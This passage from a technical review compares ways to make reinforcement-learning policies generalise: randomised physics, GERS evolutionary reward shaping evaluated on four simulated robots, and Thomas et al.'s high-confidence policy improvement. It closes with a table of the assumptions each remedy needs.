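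*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares randomised physics with GERS, a method that changes the reward. The researchers varied two physical properties for four simulated robots, such as torso mass and floor friction, between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. Plain PPO trained only on the normal setting, while the randomised version also trained on 25 others. The table gives the average return on 100 new settings over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

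| Robot | Plain PPO | Randomised physics | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

Randomising the physics raised the average return on all four robots. The training and test settings came from the same range, so training used knowledge of the test conditions that an engineer with a real robot may lack.

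### Changing the reward to suit validation scores

GERS is meant for a learner that can record full episodes in one environment but gets only a total score from others. The researchers' example is a program that looks for weaknesses in computer networks, trained on a test network and scored on a client's private one. The learner can't compute ordinary policy updates from a total score, but it can use the score to adjust the reward on which it trains:

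1. Train a policy with PPO on the normal reward.
2. Create 60 altered rewards, each adding a different weighted sum of the state and action values to the normal one.
3. Continue training a copy of the current policy on each altered reward, for 81,920 steps.
4. Score all 60 policies on 25 validation environments, using the normal reward.
5. Keep the policy with the highest score, use the ranking to propose better weights, and repeat for up to 100 rounds.

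The assumption is that some change to the reward will steer training in the normal environment towards behaviour that also works in the others. GERS beat plain PPO on all four robots. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, but the test could not have produced a significant result with only five runs per method. Even a perfect separation between the methods would have given a two-sided p-value of 0.0079, above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. The pendulum and the hopper both reached that minimum.

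A more serious problem is that the altered reward may not be the cause of the improvement. GERS repeatedly keeps the best of 60 policies, and selecting them on 25 varied environments could improve generalisation even with an unchanged reward. The researchers acknowledge this and propose repeating the procedure with a fixed reward. The search for weights also never converged, which they attribute mainly to noisy rankings from short training runs.

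The method also needs a lot of compute. A full search takes 6,000 training runs, totalling about 490 million steps, and 600,000 validation episodes, whereas plain PPO takes 30 million steps. The method helps when access to data is restricted, but not when episodes are scarce. Its performance also dropped sharply when both physical properties went far beyond the range of the validation environments.

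### Keeping the old policy until a better one passes a test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method for improving a policy that is already in use. The method searches for a better candidate on a fifth of the recorded episodes and reserves the rest for a single test. The test uses importance sampling to compute a lower bound on the candidate's true return. The candidate replaces the old policy only if this bound reaches a chosen threshold, usually the old policy's estimated return.

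This controls the damage from overfitting, but an overfitted candidate will usually fail the test and leave the engineer with no improvement. Thomas and colleagues therefore also restrain the search. They consider only mixtures of the old policy π₀ with a new one π,

α · π(a | s) + (1 − α) · π₀(a | s),

and choose α by cross-validation. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture must take it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

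Mixing also limits the importance weights. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, an unrestricted policy can have a weight of 2 at every step, or about a million after 20 steps. With α = 0.1, the weight is at most 1.1 per step, or about 7 after 20 steps, so no single recorded episode can dominate the estimate.

The method was tested on the standard mountain-car task at 95 percent confidence. With a bound that requires no assumption about the shape of the return distribution, it never changed the policy after 50 episodes but found an improvement after 900. Cross-validating α reduced the 900 episodes to 400. Less strict bounds needed less data, and a bootstrap bound supported improvements after as few as 50 episodes when the method ran repeatedly and collected new data with each accepted policy. Fewer than 0.6 percent of the mountain-car tests wrongly accepted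 a policy, well below the 5 percent allowed.

The allowance applies to each test, so the chance of at least one bad replacement grows with the number of rounds. The guarantee also assumes the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because customers' behaviour changes, and in such cases the guarantee is only approximate. The threshold is itself an estimate, and if it is too low, a candidate can pass and still be worse than the old policy.

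### Comparing the remedies by the knowledge they need

| Remedy | What the engineer has to know or assume | Result if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter planning horizon | Nearby rewards are a good guide to the best action | The policy misses distant rewards |
| Penalty on decisive policies | New tasks lead to much the same histories as training tasks | No guarantee, and needlessly random actions |
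| PAC-Bayes control | Environments are independent and come from one source; a sensible prior | An invalid guarantee, or with a poor prior a loose one |
| Image augmentation | How each alteration affects the right action | The policy learns wrong actions |
| Randomised physics | Which quantities vary, and how far | The policy fails outside the range or compromises too much |
| Reward shaping | Validation environments represent the real ones | The policy suits the wrong conditions |
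| High-confidence improvement | The old policy's action probabilities; an environment that doesn't change | Bad candidates may pass the test |

Data can help to set the strength of a remedy. Cross-validation worked reasonably well for choosing the discount factor and the mixing weight α, though it needs some episodes held out from training. It is harder to tell from the data whether the remedy's assumption is true. Training episodes from five rooms with similar floors contain no evidence about a room with a slippery floor, and a policy trained on too narrow a range of friction will score at least as well in the simulator as one trained on the right range.

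The remedies also differ in the consequences of a mistake. A poor PAC-Bayes prior weakens the guarantee, but engineers can see this before they use the policy. An overly strict test of a new policy leaves the old one in place. A wrong belief about physics, or about which image changes are harmless, may go unnoticed until the policy fails. An engineer who is unsure of such beliefs and already has a tolerable policy has good reason to prefer the high-confidence test, even though it may need hundreds of episodes before it allows any change.
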